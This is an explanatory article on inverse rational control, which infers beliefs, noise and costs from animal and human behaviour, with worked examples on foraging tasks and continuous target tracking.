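# Inverse rational control: inferring beliefs, noise and costs from animal and human sensorimotor behavior

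## Acting sensibly on a wrong model of the world

Inverse rational control is a family of methods from computational neuroscience for estimating, from recorded behavior, what an animal or person assumes about the world, how noisy their senses and movements are, and what they find costly or rewarding. Researchers suppose that the animal or person acts as well as they can on their own understanding of the task, which may be wrong. They write down a mathematical model of such an agent, with its assumptions, noise and costs as adjustable numbers, and look for the values that best explain the behavior. Most of the work concerns laboratory tasks in which perception and movement happen together, such as following a target with a cursor or steering through a virtual landscape.

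When a person tries to keep a mouse cursor on a dot that wanders at random across a screen, the cursor trails the dot. Her vision may be blurry. If each glimpse is unreliable, it makes sense to average over several, and the average is always a little out of date. She may also make only small corrections and accept the gap because moving her hand takes effort. Or she may have the wrong idea of how the dot moves. If she thinks it hardly moves, she will attribute a real jump to her own poor eyesight and wait for more evidence. A false belief can also make her overshoot. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub, Rothkopf and Diedrichsen, 2022) describes a tracker who wrongly believes the dot has a persistent velocity, moves past it and has to come back.

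An analyst who wants to know which of these is going on needs a model with room for all of them.

### The agent's problem

The usual choice is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the state of the world directly. It has a set of states $s$ (here, the positions of dot and cursor), a set of actions $a$ (hand movements) and a set of observations $o$ (noisy visual impressions). A transition rule $T$ gives the probability of the next state based only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. An observation rule $O$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A reward function $R$ scores what happens, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

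Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, present POMDPs as the extension of Bayesian decision theory from a single choice to a sequence of choices. They contrast POMDPs with chess, where the board shows the whole state of the game. A person walking on rough ground cannot see the whole state of their surroundings, and always choosing the action that looks best at the moment can be a poor way to reach a goal several steps away.

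Since the agent cannot see the state, it has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, write the rule for revising it as

$$b_t(s_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, O(o_t \mid s_t;\theta)\int T(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1};\theta)\, b_{t-1}(s_{t-1})\, ds_{t-1}.$$

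Read from the right, the formula starts with the old belief and applies the agent's model of how the world moves to get a prediction. It then multiplies the prediction by how well each candidate state accounts for the new observation. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameters $\theta$ are the agent's own, so the agent predicts with the transition rule it believes in, whether or not the world follows that rule.

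The agent also needs a policy, a rule that turns beliefs into actions. The value of taking action $a$ while holding belief $b$ is

$$Q(b,a;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\!\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(b',a';\theta)\right],$$

the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well from whatever belief $b'$ comes next. The best policy picks the action with the highest value. Treating the belief as if it were the state turns the problem into an ordinary, fully visible decision process, for which standard solution methods exist. The expectation, though, again runs over the agent's own model. A mistaken internal model therefore does damage twice, once when the agent works out where things are and again when it works out what its actions will lead to.

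Kwon and colleagues call the resulting behavior "rational but not optimal". It is the best anyone could do with those assumptions and costs, but someone with the right assumptions could do better. Xaq Pitkow, one of the method's originators, told the neuroscience writer Cashin-Garbutt (2021, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*) that rational means "optimal but for the wrong model".

### A version with an exact solution

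General POMDPs are intractable, but much of the tracking work relies on one well-studied exception, the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case. In this case the world changes linearly, the costs are quadratic (for example, the squared distance from cursor to dot plus a penalty on squared movement), and all the noise is Gaussian. The optimal agent, called an LQG agent, then splits into two parts that can be computed separately.

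The first part is the Kalman filter, which maintains the belief. It predicts where things should be now, compares the prediction $\tilde{x}_t$ with the new observation $y_t$, and moves the estimate some fraction of the way across:

$$\hat{x}_t = \tilde{x}_t + K\,(y_t - \tilde{x}_t).$$

The fraction $K$ is the Kalman gain. It is close to one when observations are much more reliable than predictions and close to zero when they are much less so. The second part, the linear-quadratic regulator, takes the estimate and issues a movement in proportion to it:

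$$u_t = -L\,\hat{x}_t.$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimated gap between cursor and dot, and $L$, the control gain, falls as movement becomes more costly. (Letters vary. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of how the brain controls movement, use $L$ for the Kalman gain and $K$ for the control gain.)

We can use these two equations to work out the opening case numerically. Suppose the true standard deviation of the dot's random steps is 1. Let $\sigma$ be the tracker's perceptual uncertainty, the standard deviation of the noise in her observations, and let $r$ be her effort cost, the weight on squared movement relative to squared distance from the dot. Solving for the long-run gains gives the following.

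| Tracker | $\sigma$ | Believed step size | $r$ | $K$ | $L$ | Share of the gap closed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 62% |
| Blurrier vision | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 1 | 39% |
| Thinks the dot is sluggish | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 1 | 39% |
| Perfect vision, dislikes moving | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.39 | 39% |

If the dot jumps and then stays put, the last three trackers follow the same path on average, and only the scatter around it differs. Sensory noise makes the cursor of the tracker with blurry vision jitter twice as much as the cursor of the tracker with the false belief, and does not affect the fourth tracker's cursor. So an analyst cannot tell these three trackers apart by their lag alone and has to use the fine structure of the whole recording.

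The three slow trackers also differ in whether their behavior is optimal. The one with blurry vision is doing the best her eyes allow. The one who dislikes moving is doing the best she can given her own costs, though an experimenter who scores only the distance to the dot will give her a lower score. The one who thinks the dot is sluggish is making a mistake, because with her eyes and her goal she should close 62% of the gap instead of 39%. She is still rational in the sense used here, because 39% would be right if dots moved the way she thinks they do.

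### The experimenter's problem

Unlike the tracker, who never knows the true state, the experimenter knows it at every moment because the computer that draws the dot also records its position. Both know the tracker's actions, but only the tracker has access to her observations and belief.

Kwon and colleagues use separate letters for the two sets of parameters. The world parameters $\phi$ describe how the state actually changes and what actually earns a reward. The experimenter chose them and knows them. The agent parameters $\theta$ describe how the agent takes the task to be, together with its noise and its subjective rewards, and the experimenter has to infer them. In the table, the dot's true step size of 1 belongs to $\phi$, while the believed step size, $\sigma$ and $r$ belong to $\theta$. When a tracker's beliefs about the dot are right, the corresponding entries in $\theta$ and $\phi$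 agree, and the experimenter can learn this from the data instead of assuming it.

In the model of Kwon and colleagues, the agent can be wrong about the world but not about how reliable its own observations are, because a single observation rule, governed by $\theta$, both generates the noisy observations and determines how much the agent trusts them. Straub and colleagues make the same choice in their tracking models, where only the agent's beliefs about the target's motion can be wrong.

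Because the observations are private, the experimenter cannot replay the belief update to find out what the agent believed. The split between filter and regulator no longer helps either, since the experimenter sees only their combined effect on the hand. To score a candidate $\theta$, the analyst has to average over all the observations the agent might have had. How much is hidden depends on the task. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse POMDP*, studied a simulated forager whose sensory cues the experimenter could record in full, so only the beliefs remained to be inferred. Such an inference gives the experimenter a probability distribution over the agent's beliefs, which are themselves a probability distribution.

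### What is new and what is inherited

Most related methods solve for one part of $\theta$ and take the rest as given. In the best-known, inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst looks for rewards that would make the observed behavior sensible, and usually assumes that the agent knows how the world works. With the tracker who thinks the dot is sluggish, the analyst would then have to explain the effects of her false belief in some other way, perhaps as a dislike of moving. Like the newer approach, some earlier work allowed for partial observability. Rothkopf and Hayhoe trace the inversion of POMDPs to machine-learning work from 2011, but Wu and colleagues point out that this work still took the dynamics as known.

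Other researchers hold the rewards fixed and fit the beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine estimate what a user believes about the dynamics of a system so that they can help the user control it. Inverse rational control aims to fit both rewards and beliefs at once, for an agent that cannot see the full state.

The term "inverse optimal control" has several meanings in this literature, so what a paper holds fixed is a better guide to its method than the name it uses. Wu and colleagues, like Kwon and colleagues, reserve the term for methods that infer the agent's model of the dynamics when the costs are given. In studies of arm movement, it tends to mean the opposite, inferring the costs. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* uses it for a search for the mixture of costs behind people's reaches. For the most typical participant,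 energy made up 58% of the total cost and the angular acceleration of the joints 28%. Straub and colleagues use the term for a joint fit of noise, costs and beliefs, which is effectively inverse rational control.

The inverse question predates this work. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman, after whom the Kalman filter is named, took a linear control rule as given and asked for which costs, if any, it would be optimal. He was asking about engineered systems, and applying the question to animals required a reason to think that they are at least roughly optimal controllers.

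Part of the reason came from perception research. In ideal-observer analysis, a researcher computes the best possible use of noisy sensory data and compares people with that standard. This method labels any shortfall as inefficiency without explaining it. Rothkopf and Hayhoe recount an experiment in which people divided their gaze between two places to catch a brief event. When the task was easy, they got slightly worse with practice, which an ideal observer would not do. The modelers could explain this pattern by assuming that people gave up a few detections to make fewer eye movements. They estimated the penalty for each extra shift of gaze at about 1.55 percentage points of detection probability.

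Research on movement supplied the other part. Almani and colleagues describe a succession of theories in which the brain minimizes some quantity, such as the jerkiness of the hand's path or changes in joint torque. Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan then treated movement as feedback control under noise. Their optimal controller corrects the errors that matter to the task and lets the others vary, much as people do. Research on movement also gave neuroscience the idea of an internal or forward model, which predicts the result of a motor command before the slow sensory feedback arrives. But these were forward theories, in which the modeler proposed a cost and checked the predicted movements against real ones. Forward POMDP models of perception took a similar approach. For example, *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* models animals judging the motion of random dots and assumes that training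 has given them the optimal policy.

Cognitive scientists had also been using inversion to model how people understand one another. In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer explains someone's actions by working backward to the beliefs and desires that would produce them. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this framework as treating agents as POMDP planners whose beliefs may be false. Wu and colleagues consider it the closest relative of their own method, which they say goes further by allowing the hidden variables to change over time and by recovering the agent's assumed dynamics along with its rewards. Their method also has a different purpose, which is to let scientists infer an agent's beliefs from recorded behavior.

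Wu and colleagues called their 2018 method an inverse POMDP. The name "inverse rational control" was in use by 2019, when Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow extended the idea to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, a title that Kwon and colleagues reused. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) brought the idea to a wider audience in neuroscience.

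### A family of rational agents

Inferring rewards and beliefs together is ill-posed in general, as Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge, because too many combinations fit the behavior. All of these methods make the problem solvable by restricting the candidates. The analyst fixes the structure of the task, for example that a dot takes random steps and that moving has a cost, and leaves a modest number of parameters free. Each setting of the parameters defines an agent that would behave optimally if the world and its own preferences were as that setting describes. As Pitkow explained to Cashin-Garbutt, researchers then give this family of artificial agents the same task the animal faced, find the agent that behaves most like the animal, and attribute that agent's assumptions and preferences to the animal.

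The family can include agents with stranger errors than a wrong step size. Wu and colleagues suggest letting an agent believe that two independent food sources are linked, or that a fixed reward rate drifts, and then testing whether a real animal holds such a superstition. However, the procedure can only return an agent from within the family. That agent is rational by construction, and Daptardar and colleagues warn that a fit to real data does not show that the animal belongs to the family. They propose widening the family where needed, which invites the objection that, with enough freedom, any behavior is optimal under some set of assumptions.

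## Recovering beliefs and values from foraging choices

The first worked-out version of inverse rational control concerns an animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears in each box at random and disappears at random if the animal does not take it. The animal cannot see inside the boxes. It can press a button to open the box in front of it, walk to the other box, or rest at a spot halfway between them. *Inverse POMDP* (Wu and colleagues) describes the simpler form of the task, in which the animal learns about a box only by opening it. In the companion paper *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), each box also shows one of five colors, and a redder color means food is more likely to be inside.

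Food gives the animal a reward of 1. Opening a box subtracts 0.3, walking from one box to the other subtracts 0.4, and resting in the middle adds a small reward that represents grooming. The animal can't be wrong about these values because they are its own preferences, but it can be wrong about how fast food appears and disappears in each box. Unlike the agents of Kwon and colleagues, it can also be wrong about how much its observations reveal. The experimenter generates and records the colors, so the true reliability of the color cue belongs to $\phi$, while the animal's belief about that reliability belongs to $\theta$.

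### One belief, worked by hand

Let $g$ be the chance per time step that food appears in an empty box, and $d$ the chance that food already there disappears. If $b_t$ is the agent's belief that a box holds food, and no new evidence arrives, then

$$b_{t+1} = g\,(1-b_t) + (1-d)\,b_t.$$

Suppose the true values are $g = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$, as in *Inverse POMDP*. The agent has $d$ right but believes $g = 0.2$, so it thinks food comes back twice as fast as it does. It has just opened the box, so it knows the box is empty. After one step, its belief that the box contains food is 0.2. After two steps, it is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$.

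| Steps since opening | Actual chance of food | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.66 |

A press costs 0.3, so it pays for itself once the chance of food passes 0.3. The agent thinks this happens after two steps, but it takes four. If the agent presses after two, it expects to come out 0.06 ahead and on average loses 0.11. (An agent that plans ahead may hold out past the break-even point, but it plans with the same false numbers.)

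When the agent opens the box, its belief correctly drops to zero whatever it finds, because either the box was empty or the agent has just eaten the food. The belief then starts rising too fast again. However many empty boxes the agent opens, it never concludes that 0.2 was too high, because Wu and colleagues assume that the agent takes its parameters as known. A real animal would presumably learn something from the empty boxes.

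The agent also updates its belief when it sees a color. With the settings Wu and colleagues chose, the reddest color is about five times as likely when there is food as when there is none. Seeing it should raise an agent's belief that food is present from 0.36 to 0.74. With the correct rate, the belief would have risen from 0.19 to 0.54, so even strong evidence leaves some of the original error in place.

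### Making the problem small enough to solve

A belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many situations to plan for. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the belief about each box into a fixed number of bins. They argue that this loses little realism, since an animal probably cannot tell 70% confidence from 80%. With two boxes, the agent's situation consists of one bin for each box, its location, and whether it has just obtained food, and standard algorithms can find the best action for every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of boxes. With ten bins per box, there are 100 combinations of beliefs for two boxes and 1,000 for three. Steering through a continuous landscape requires a different approach, which Kwon and colleagues developed.

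Wu and colleagues also let the belief move at random into neighboring bins. Because of this randomness, an experimenter who has recorded every color and every opened box can compute only the probability of each belief for a candidate $\theta$, rather than reconstruct the agent's beliefs exactly.

One more change makes the agent slightly irrational. A perfectly rational agent never takes an inferior action, so a single slip would rule out every candidate $\theta$ under which it was a slip. The choice also jumps abruptly from one action to another as $\theta$ changes, which leaves the analyst no slope to follow toward a better fit. Wu and colleagues replace the strict choice with a softmax rule,

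$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{Q(b,a)/\tau},$$

under which better actions are more likely but not certain. They set the "temperature" $\tau$ to 0.2 in their simulations. The agent is then 2.7 times as likely to take an action as one that is worth 0.2 less, and about 150 times as likely as one that is worth 1 less. It rarely does anything foolish, but it often picks the second-best option when the difference is small.

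### The fitting loop

To find $\theta$, Wu and colleagues use expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting models with hidden variables, here the sequence of beliefs. The analyst knows neither the beliefs nor the parameters, but could infer the beliefs given the parameters, and could find the parameters fairly easily given the beliefs. They therefore start with a guess at the parameters, then alternate between inferring the beliefs and updating the parameters.

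In the expectation step, the analyst holds $\theta$ fixed and computes the probability of each belief at each moment, given everything the agent saw and did, including after that moment. For example, if the agent walks to box 2 and opens it, the agent was probably already fairly confident about box 2 when it set off.

In the maximization step, the analyst changes $\theta$ to increase

$$\Big\langle \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid b_t;\theta) \;+\; \sum_t \log P(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_{t+1};\theta) \Big\rangle,$$

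where the angle brackets mean an average over the belief sequences from the expectation step. The first sum measures how well the agent's actions fit its beliefs and the second how well its beliefs follow from one another. Costs and rewards affect only the first sum, while the assumed rates affect both. The parameters $\phi$ of the real world do not appear at all. Once the analyst has a record of what the agent saw, it no longer matters how the world produced it.

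Each new $\theta$ describes a different agent with a different best policy, so the analyst has to solve the planning problem again before the next iteration. Wu and colleagues show that the slope of the action values with respect to each parameter can be found by solving a set of linear equations. The analyst can use these slopes to adjust all the parameters at once, whereas some earlier work on theory of mind tried every combination on a grid. The fit improves with every iteration, but it can converge to a local optimum.

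### How well it recovers a simulated forager

Wu and colleagues tested the loop on simulated agents whose parameters they had set themselves. They fitted the model to 5,000 time steps of behavior. *Inverse POMDP* gives these results for a typical data set.

| Parameter | Agent's value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food appears, box 1 | 0.10 | 0.1225 | +23% |
| Food appears, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.1256 | +26% |
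| Food disappears, box 1 | 0.01 | 0.0077 | −23% |
| Food disappears, box 2 | 0.01 | 0.0124 | +24% |
| Reward for resting | 0.05 | 0.0360 | −28% |
| Cost of a step of travel | 0.20 | 0.2080 | +4% |
| Cost of opening a box | 0.30 | 0.4424 | +47% |

The estimates are in the right region, but only the travel cost is close to its true value. The largest errors should have opposite effects on behavior. The fitted agent believes food returns faster than the real agent does, which should make it open boxes more often, but it also assigns a higher cost to opening them, which should make it open them less often. Wu and colleagues explain a similar discrepancy this way in the companion paper. So even in a clean simulation, an error in an estimated belief can partly compensate for an error in an estimated cost.

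Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with more. They also built a second agent from the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original agent, spent about as much time in each place and left similar gaps between presses. They take this similarity as a success for the method, but it also means that an agent can overestimate the cost of a press by almost half and still produce similar statistics.

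The agent in the table assumed the correct rates, so that simulation did not test whether false beliefs can be recovered. The simulation with colors tested this with an agent that believed food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 per step (the true value was 0.15), expected food to disappear about twice as fast as it did, and treated the colors as more reliable evidence than they were. The inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's actual beliefs.

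These tests show only that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated forager was rational apart from the softmax noise and the analysts gave their model the correct task structure.

### Looking for the beliefs in the brain

Neuroscientists can compare neural activity with a light on a screen or a movement of the arm, but they cannot measure a belief directly. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* proposes comparing neural activity with the beliefs inferred from behavior, and divides this comparison into encoding, recoding and decoding.

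Encoding concerns whether neural activity contains the inferred belief, so that a researcher can estimate one from the other. Recoding concerns how the encoded belief changes over time. If a researcher estimates the belief from neural activity and the agent then sees a red box, an estimate made a moment later should have changed as the agent's update rule predicts. Decoding here refers to the brain's own use of the signal, and the test is whether the belief estimated from neural activity predicts the agent's next action according to the fitted policy.

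The "brain" in the demonstration was an artificial neural network. According to the group's published code, XaqLab's *IRC_TwoSiteForaging*, the researchers trained the network to imitate many simulated foragers facing different versions of the task. They then ran it on a new version, fitted its behavior with inverse rational control, and found the inferred beliefs in its internal activity, along with dynamics that matched the update rule. This is a better test than fitting a forager with known parameters, because the researchers had not specified how the network should represent beliefs. But the network had learned by copying rational agents, so it was likely to contain rational beliefs.

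In a real brain, a match in encoding alone would be weak evidence. When there are no colors, the belief about a box depends only on the time since the animal last opened it, as the worked example shows, so any neuron that tracks elapsed time will appear to encode the belief. Recoding is a more demanding test, because the activity of a neuron that tracks only elapsed time would not jump when a box turns red. Pitkow emphasized this test when he told Medical Xpress (2020) that confidence would come from seeing the modeled thoughts and the brain's representations of them change in parallel.

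A failed match would also be hard to interpret, because researchers may have inferred the belief correctly but been wrong about how neurons encode it. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that researchers need a separate "linking hypothesis" about this encoding. Neurons might represent a belief as a probability, the logarithm of a probability or a set of samples.

Even a signal that passes all three tests may really be attention or preparation for movement. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), which finds traces of mice's expectations at every level of processing from early sensory areas to motor ones, addresses this objection to some of its signals. It argues that the label matters less than whether the signal has the properties of an expectation, such as predicting the animal's choices. That is reasonable, but a signal can predict a choice without causing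 it, and researchers have to interfere with the brain to find out whether the signal is a cause.

### Real foragers

The first fit of inverse rational control to real behavior used the continuous version, on monkeys steering through a virtual landscape, according to *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022). Several groups have since studied real animals in tasks much like the two-box task, but each of the studies below uses only part of the approach.

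In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (2024), Shahidi, Franch and colleagues, including Schrater and Pitkow, recorded wirelessly from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys as they moved freely between two food boxes 120 cm apart. Food became available at each box after a random delay and stayed available until the monkey pressed the button. The average delay was between 10 and 30 seconds, depending on the box and the block of trials. After a 10-second wait, the chance of food was 63% on a schedule with a 10-second average delay and 28% on one with a 30-second average. The monkeys had no cue indicating which schedule was running.

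Over 8,862 presses, the monkeys behaved as if they expected more from a longer wait. After a failed press, they waited longer before the next one than they did after a rewarded press, by 10% if the failed press had followed a short wait and by 42% if it had followed a long one. They were also more likely to leave for the other box when the failed press had followed a long wait. Shahidi and colleagues then used neural activity to estimate how long the monkey had been waiting and how rewarding the box had been. These estimates predicted the monkey's next action better than the true values did, although the true values better predicted whether the next press would bring food. This is expected if the neurons encode the monkey's own view of the situation, because the monkey chooses based on its beliefs, whereas food depends on the true situation.

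Shahidi and colleagues did not fit $\theta$. They can say that the neurons carry something like a subjective estimate, but not, for instance, that a monkey mistook a 10-second box for a 15-second one. Their simulations also show why such a fit would need the timing of individual presses. One simulated agent ignored time and left after a run of failures, and another knew the exact chance of food in both boxes. Both divided their presses between the boxes roughly in proportion to the food they got, as real animals do.

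Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey with three boxes and noisy color cues. They assumed the monkey's internal model was correct instead of fitting it, and computed the beliefs that would follow. These beliefs behaved much like a timer that ran faster for better boxes. They then looked for the rules that linked beliefs to actions. The rules did not have to be optimal, and the analysis allowed for the monkey switching among three of them. An initial analysis suggested that the monkey's strategy changed over time. If so, a single $\theta$ for the whole recording would average over different strategies and might describe none of them.

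Work with mice raises a more basic doubt about the family of agents. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, gave mice two water ports, only one of which was active at a time. In the basic version, each try at the active port had a 90% chance of reward and a 30% chance of making the other port active. A single reward proves that a port was active, so a mouse that understands the task should ignore the number of earlier rewards and count only the failures since the last one. The 18 mice did this after about ten days of training, but in the first three days they stayed longer at ports that had rewarded them more often. At that stage they seem to have been adding up rewards and failures without inferring a hidden state at all, rather than using the correct model with the wrong rates. Fitting rational foragers to their behavior would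 still have produced a set of rates.

The trained mice also adjusted to how often an active port gave a reward. After a reward, the port has a 70% chance of still being active. One failure lowers this chance to about 19% if active ports reward 90% of tries, but only to 62% if they reward 30%. When Vertechi and colleagues lowered the reward rate from 90% to 30%, mice tolerated about 1.8 more failures before leaving.

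Vertechi and colleagues then used light to silence parts of the mice's frontal cortex. With the orbitofrontal cortex silenced, the mice were again swayed by the number of past rewards. With the neighboring anterior cingulate cortex silenced, they left later but still ignored how many rewards they had received.

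## Measuring perception by continuous target tracking

A person following a moving target with a cursor produces a measurement on every video frame, while a forager makes a choice every few seconds. Vision researchers developed the tracking task as a faster way to measure how well people see.

### Why forced-choice experiments are slow

Vision scientists usually measure thresholds, the smallest differences between stimuli that a person can reliably detect. In a forced-choice task, the person must pick one of two answers even when unsure. *3D motion* (Bonnen, 2018), a doctoral dissertation that reprints two tracking studies from 2015 and 2017, describes a typical case. A blurry blob of light appeared for a quarter of a second, and another appeared a tenth of a second after it vanished. One blob was in the center and the other was in one of nine positions along a horizontal line. The observer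 said whether the second blob was to the left or right of the first.

The standard analysis, signal detection theory, assumes that each blob gives the observer an impression of its position with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the perceptual uncertainty. The observer compares two noisy impressions, so the noise in the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the second blob is a distance $\delta$ to the right, the chance of answering "right" is

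$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When $\delta$ equals $\sigma$, this comes to 76%. The experimenter therefore looks for the offset at which the observer answers "right" 76% of the time, and that offset is an estimate of $\sigma$. A habit of favoring one answer shifts the whole curve sideways but leaves its slope alone, so the method can separate bias from sensitivity.

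Each answer carries at most one bit of information. If the true rate is 76%, the observed rate after 30 answers has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and rates of 68% and 84% imply values of $\sigma$ that differ by a factor of two. Bonnen and colleagues therefore collected 30 answers at each of nine positions, three times over, for each of six blob widths, a total of 4,860 answers per observer. Untrained observers get bored, and Straub and colleagues note that waning attention adds further noise, so laboratories often rely on a few practiced observers.

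### Following the blob

In the 2015 study, Bonnen and colleagues showed the same blobs but let them wander at random for 20 seconds at a time, while the observer tried to keep a small red cursor on the blob's center. The blob took a new random step 60 times a second, with a standard deviation of one pixel in each direction. Flickering visual noise covered the background. The total light in the blob stayed constant, so a wider blob was fainter and harder to locate. Three of the study's authors served as the observers, and each tracked every blob width for 400 seconds, or 24,000 frames.

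The simplest way to summarize such a recording is a cross-correlogram, which plots the correlation between the target's velocity and the cursor's velocity some time $\tau$ later:

$$C(\tau) = \mathrm{corr}\big(v_{\text{target}}(t),\; v_{\text{cursor}}(t+\tau)\big).$$

Velocities work better than positions here because a wandering target's steps are independent of one another, while its positions, each close to the last, correlate over a wide range of delays. A correlation at 300 milliseconds therefore means the cursor is responding to what the target did 300 milliseconds earlier. If the whole process from eye to hand is linear, the curve has the same shape as the hand's average response to a single sudden jump of the target.

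The height of the peak reflects how closely the cursor's movements match the target's, its lag reflects how far behind they are in time, and its width reflects how long each target movement keeps influencing the hand. In *Continuous psychophysics shows millisecond-scale visual processing delays are faithfully preserved* (2024), Burge and Cormack found that people's curves began to rise after 150 to 200 milliseconds and peaked 50 to 75 milliseconds later. The width at half the peak's height was between 100 and 300 milliseconds.

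As Bonnen and colleagues made the blob fainter, the peak became lower, later and broader. For one observer, they report absolute correlations of at least 0.94 between any two of these three measures, so any of them would have ranked the blobs in the same order. But none of them is a threshold, so the experimenter cannot tell from a peak correlation of 0.15 how many minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) the observer's impressions are off by.

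### Treating the cursor as the estimate

To estimate $\sigma$ in the right units, Bonnen and colleagues used the Kalman filter from the opening section. They assumed that the cursor is exactly where the observer believes the target to be, and that the observer knows how large the target's steps are. The Kalman gain then depends only on the unknown $\sigma$. They chose the $\sigma$ that makes the recorded cursor path most probable given the target's path. When $\sigma$ is large, the model predicts that the cursor follows the target slowly and scatters widely.

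For each of the three observers, the tracking estimates had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the forced-choice thresholds across the six blob widths, but the estimates were about ten times too large.

Part of the gap arises because each blob in the forced-choice task stayed in place for 15 frames, and the observer could average over them. Bonnen and colleagues repeated that task with shorter presentations and found that thresholds fell as the duration increased to about three to five frames, then leveled off. Thresholds for a single frame were about twice as high as for 15, which reduces the gap from a factor of ten to about five.

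They reduced the gap further by comparing people with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the pixels. People did about 20 times worse than the ideal in the forced-choice task and about 40 times worse in tracking, and they attributed the remaining factor of two mainly to motor noise. This second correction shrinks the gap too much, because the ideal observer benefits from all 15 frames and people do not. Some of people's factor of 20 therefore comes from not averaging for long enough, which cannot hurt them in tracking, where the target moves on every frame. On the shortest presentations people were only about 11 times worse than ideal, and using that figure would make the gap nearly four.

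A reviewer of the tracking paper by Straub and colleagues later objected to their calling the gap an order of magnitude, because the original study had explained most of it. They dropped the phrase but pointed out that the uncorrected estimates do differ by about that much.

### How the hand gets counted as poor eyesight

The Kalman-filter analysis doesn't model the hand, so it counts any error in the hand's movement as part of $\sigma$. The slow trackers from the opening section show how large the resulting error in $\sigma$ can be. All three close 39% of the gap per step, but their true perceptual uncertainties are 2, 1 and 0 times the target's step size. The table adds a fourth tracker, who has perfect vision and dislikes moving but also has an unsteady hand. For each tracker, it gives the estimate of $\sigma$ that the Kalman-filter analysis would reach with unlimited data.

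| Tracker | True $\sigma$ | Action variability $\sigma_m$ | Peak correlation | Estimated $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurrier vision | 2 | 0 | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Thinks the dot is sluggish | 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Perfect vision, dislikes moving | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Perfect vision, dislikes moving, unsteady hand | 0 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 2.0 |

The analysis is right only about the first tracker, who satisfies its assumptions. It gives the third a perceptual uncertainty of 1, although she sees perfectly, because it assumes that only poor vision makes a tracker follow slowly. The first and last trackers have identical estimates and cross-correlograms. Blurry vision with a standard deviation of 2, multiplied by a gain of 0.39, adds a random error of 0.78 to each cursor movement, and an unsteady hand can add the same error.

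The analysis also leaves out reaction time. If someone copied the target's path perfectly but 200 milliseconds (12 frames) late, the analysis would estimate their perceptual uncertainty at about 16 minutes of arc, given the step size and screen of the 2015 study. Reaction time could therefore account for much of the gap without any noise in the hand. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledged that motor processes affect tracking, but assumed that they contributed equally for every blob. That assumption is enough for comparing blobs, which is why the correlations with forced-choice thresholds could be so high even though the values themselves were wrong.

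### Letting the motor factors cancel

Two later studies used this by comparing conditions that put similar demands on the hand. In 2017, Bonnen, Huk and Cormack had three people point at a target that wandered in three dimensions on a stereoscopic display, while a sensor followed the fingertip. All three tracked the target worse in depth, toward and away from them, than sideways or up and down. The cross-correlogram for depth had a lower, later and broader peak.

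Geometry was one suspect. At a viewing distance of 85 cm, a movement in depth shifts the images in the eyes by only about 8% as much as an equal sideways movement. Bonnen and colleagues shrank the sideways movements to match. This lowered the peak but hardly changed its delay, as a simulated Kalman filter also predicted, and tracking in depth was still later. (In the 2015 study fainter blobs had delayed the peak as well, so something besides noisier observations must have slowed those observers.)

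They then changed the cursor's scale so that sideways tracking needed hand movements as large as those for tracking in depth. This removed most of the remaining difference in height and width, but not the delay. The direction of the arm movement didn't explain the delay either, since people who drove the cursor up and down by moving a finger toward and away from the screen had a shorter delay.

Finally, they showed a target that was visible only through binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images. Sideways tracking of this target was about as sluggish as tracking in depth, which suggested slow processing of disparity. A 2025 study, *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion*, found later and lower peaks for depth than for sideways motion in people who followed the target with their gaze alone, so the difference arises even without arm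 movements.

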